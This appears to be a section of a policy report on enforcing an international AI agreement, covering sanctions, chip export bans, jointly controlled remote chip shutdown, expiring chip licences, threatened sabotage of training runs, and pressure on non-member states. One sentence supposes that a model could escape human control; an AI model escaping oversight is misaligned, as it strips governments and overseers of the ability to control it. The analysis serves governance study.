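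Economic sanctions can leave a violator worse off than before it cheated. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and escalate only if those failed. Roberts cites Robert Gallucci, a US negotiator, who thought sanctions helped bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. Iklé thought that sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that injured states would soon put other interests first. Roberts adds that countries rarely help punish violations that don't threaten them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. If the United States or China imposed sanctions on the other for violating an AI agreement, it would also damage its own economy.

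A narrower penalty is to stop selling the violator chips and the machines that make them. This is practical because the supply chain is concentrated, and it targets the activity that the agreement limits. But it works slowly because the violator keeps the chips it has. It would also be lopsided, since existing export controls leave the United States with less to threaten, and China would struggle to cut off a country whose companies and allies control most of the supply. A reward may work better. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some of the export bans, which would give China a benefit to lose by cheating.

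### Switching chips off under joint control

Remote disabling is faster than a trade ban because it affects chips already in use. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the executive council could disable chips whose compliance nobody can verify. China has objected to the United States controlling any switch that disables chips remotely, so the parties would probably have to share control.

Engineers could divide that control among several cryptographic keys, but governments would still have to decide how many keys a shutdown requires. If the United States and China each hold one and both are required, the violator can block its own punishment by withholding its key. If a third party also holds a key and any two are enough, the third party decides every dispute between them. Neither government is likely to let a third party and its main rival switch off its data centres.

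A licence that expires avoids the need for a shutdown order. In a design that James Petrie published in 2024, a chip stops working after a set amount of computing unless it gets a fresh licence. If renewal required both governments' approval, either could penalise a violation by refusing, and the violator could not block the penalty, just as a veto could not stop the Iran snapback. But either government could also shut down the other's chips without evidence, and hackers who found a flaw could shut down chips that hospitals and banks use. Chips hidden from the agreement might have no licence system.

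### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a deterrent that needs no treaty. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. The paper argues that this threat already exists, and that governments should make it more stable by explaining the steps of escalation in advance and keeping data centres away from cities.

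Several critics have published doubts that this kind of deterrence would be stable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the risk that rivals, unable to see each other's projects clearly, could miss a dangerous one or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja responded in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information.

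Past sabotage has mostly just delayed the programmes it targeted. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear programme in secret. Sabotage suits AI better than a slow trade ban because it could stop an unfinished training run, but it can't destroy copies of model weights that the attacker doesn't know about.

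Governments may also lack the will to attack a nuclear-armed rival. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises this problem but expects that leaders worried enough to limit their own AI would be worried enough to enforce the limits. That is plausible if they fear that any model that exceeds them could escape human control. It is less plausible in the reference case, where both states continue to train large models and want only advance warning, because few leaders would risk a war over a missing declaration.

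### States that never joined

A state that hasn't joined the agreement doesn't violate it by training a large model, but members can still limit trade with that state. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, restricts sales of certain chemicals to non-members. Scher and colleagues propose that members similarly block most sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, and possibly stop them from renting chips in member countries. Joining would then give a state access to chips as well as obligations.

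The same restrictions would have much less effect on a country that makes its own chips. *The Closing Window* suggests building the agreement around the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. It warns that coordination will become harder as more countries develop advanced AI. Attacking a non-member would also be unlawful in most cases, because the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

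India and Pakistan show how hard it is to keep up pressure on countries outside a treaty. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and both still have nuclear weapons. The Security Council condemned the tests, and the United States imposed sanctions on both countries. It lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections.
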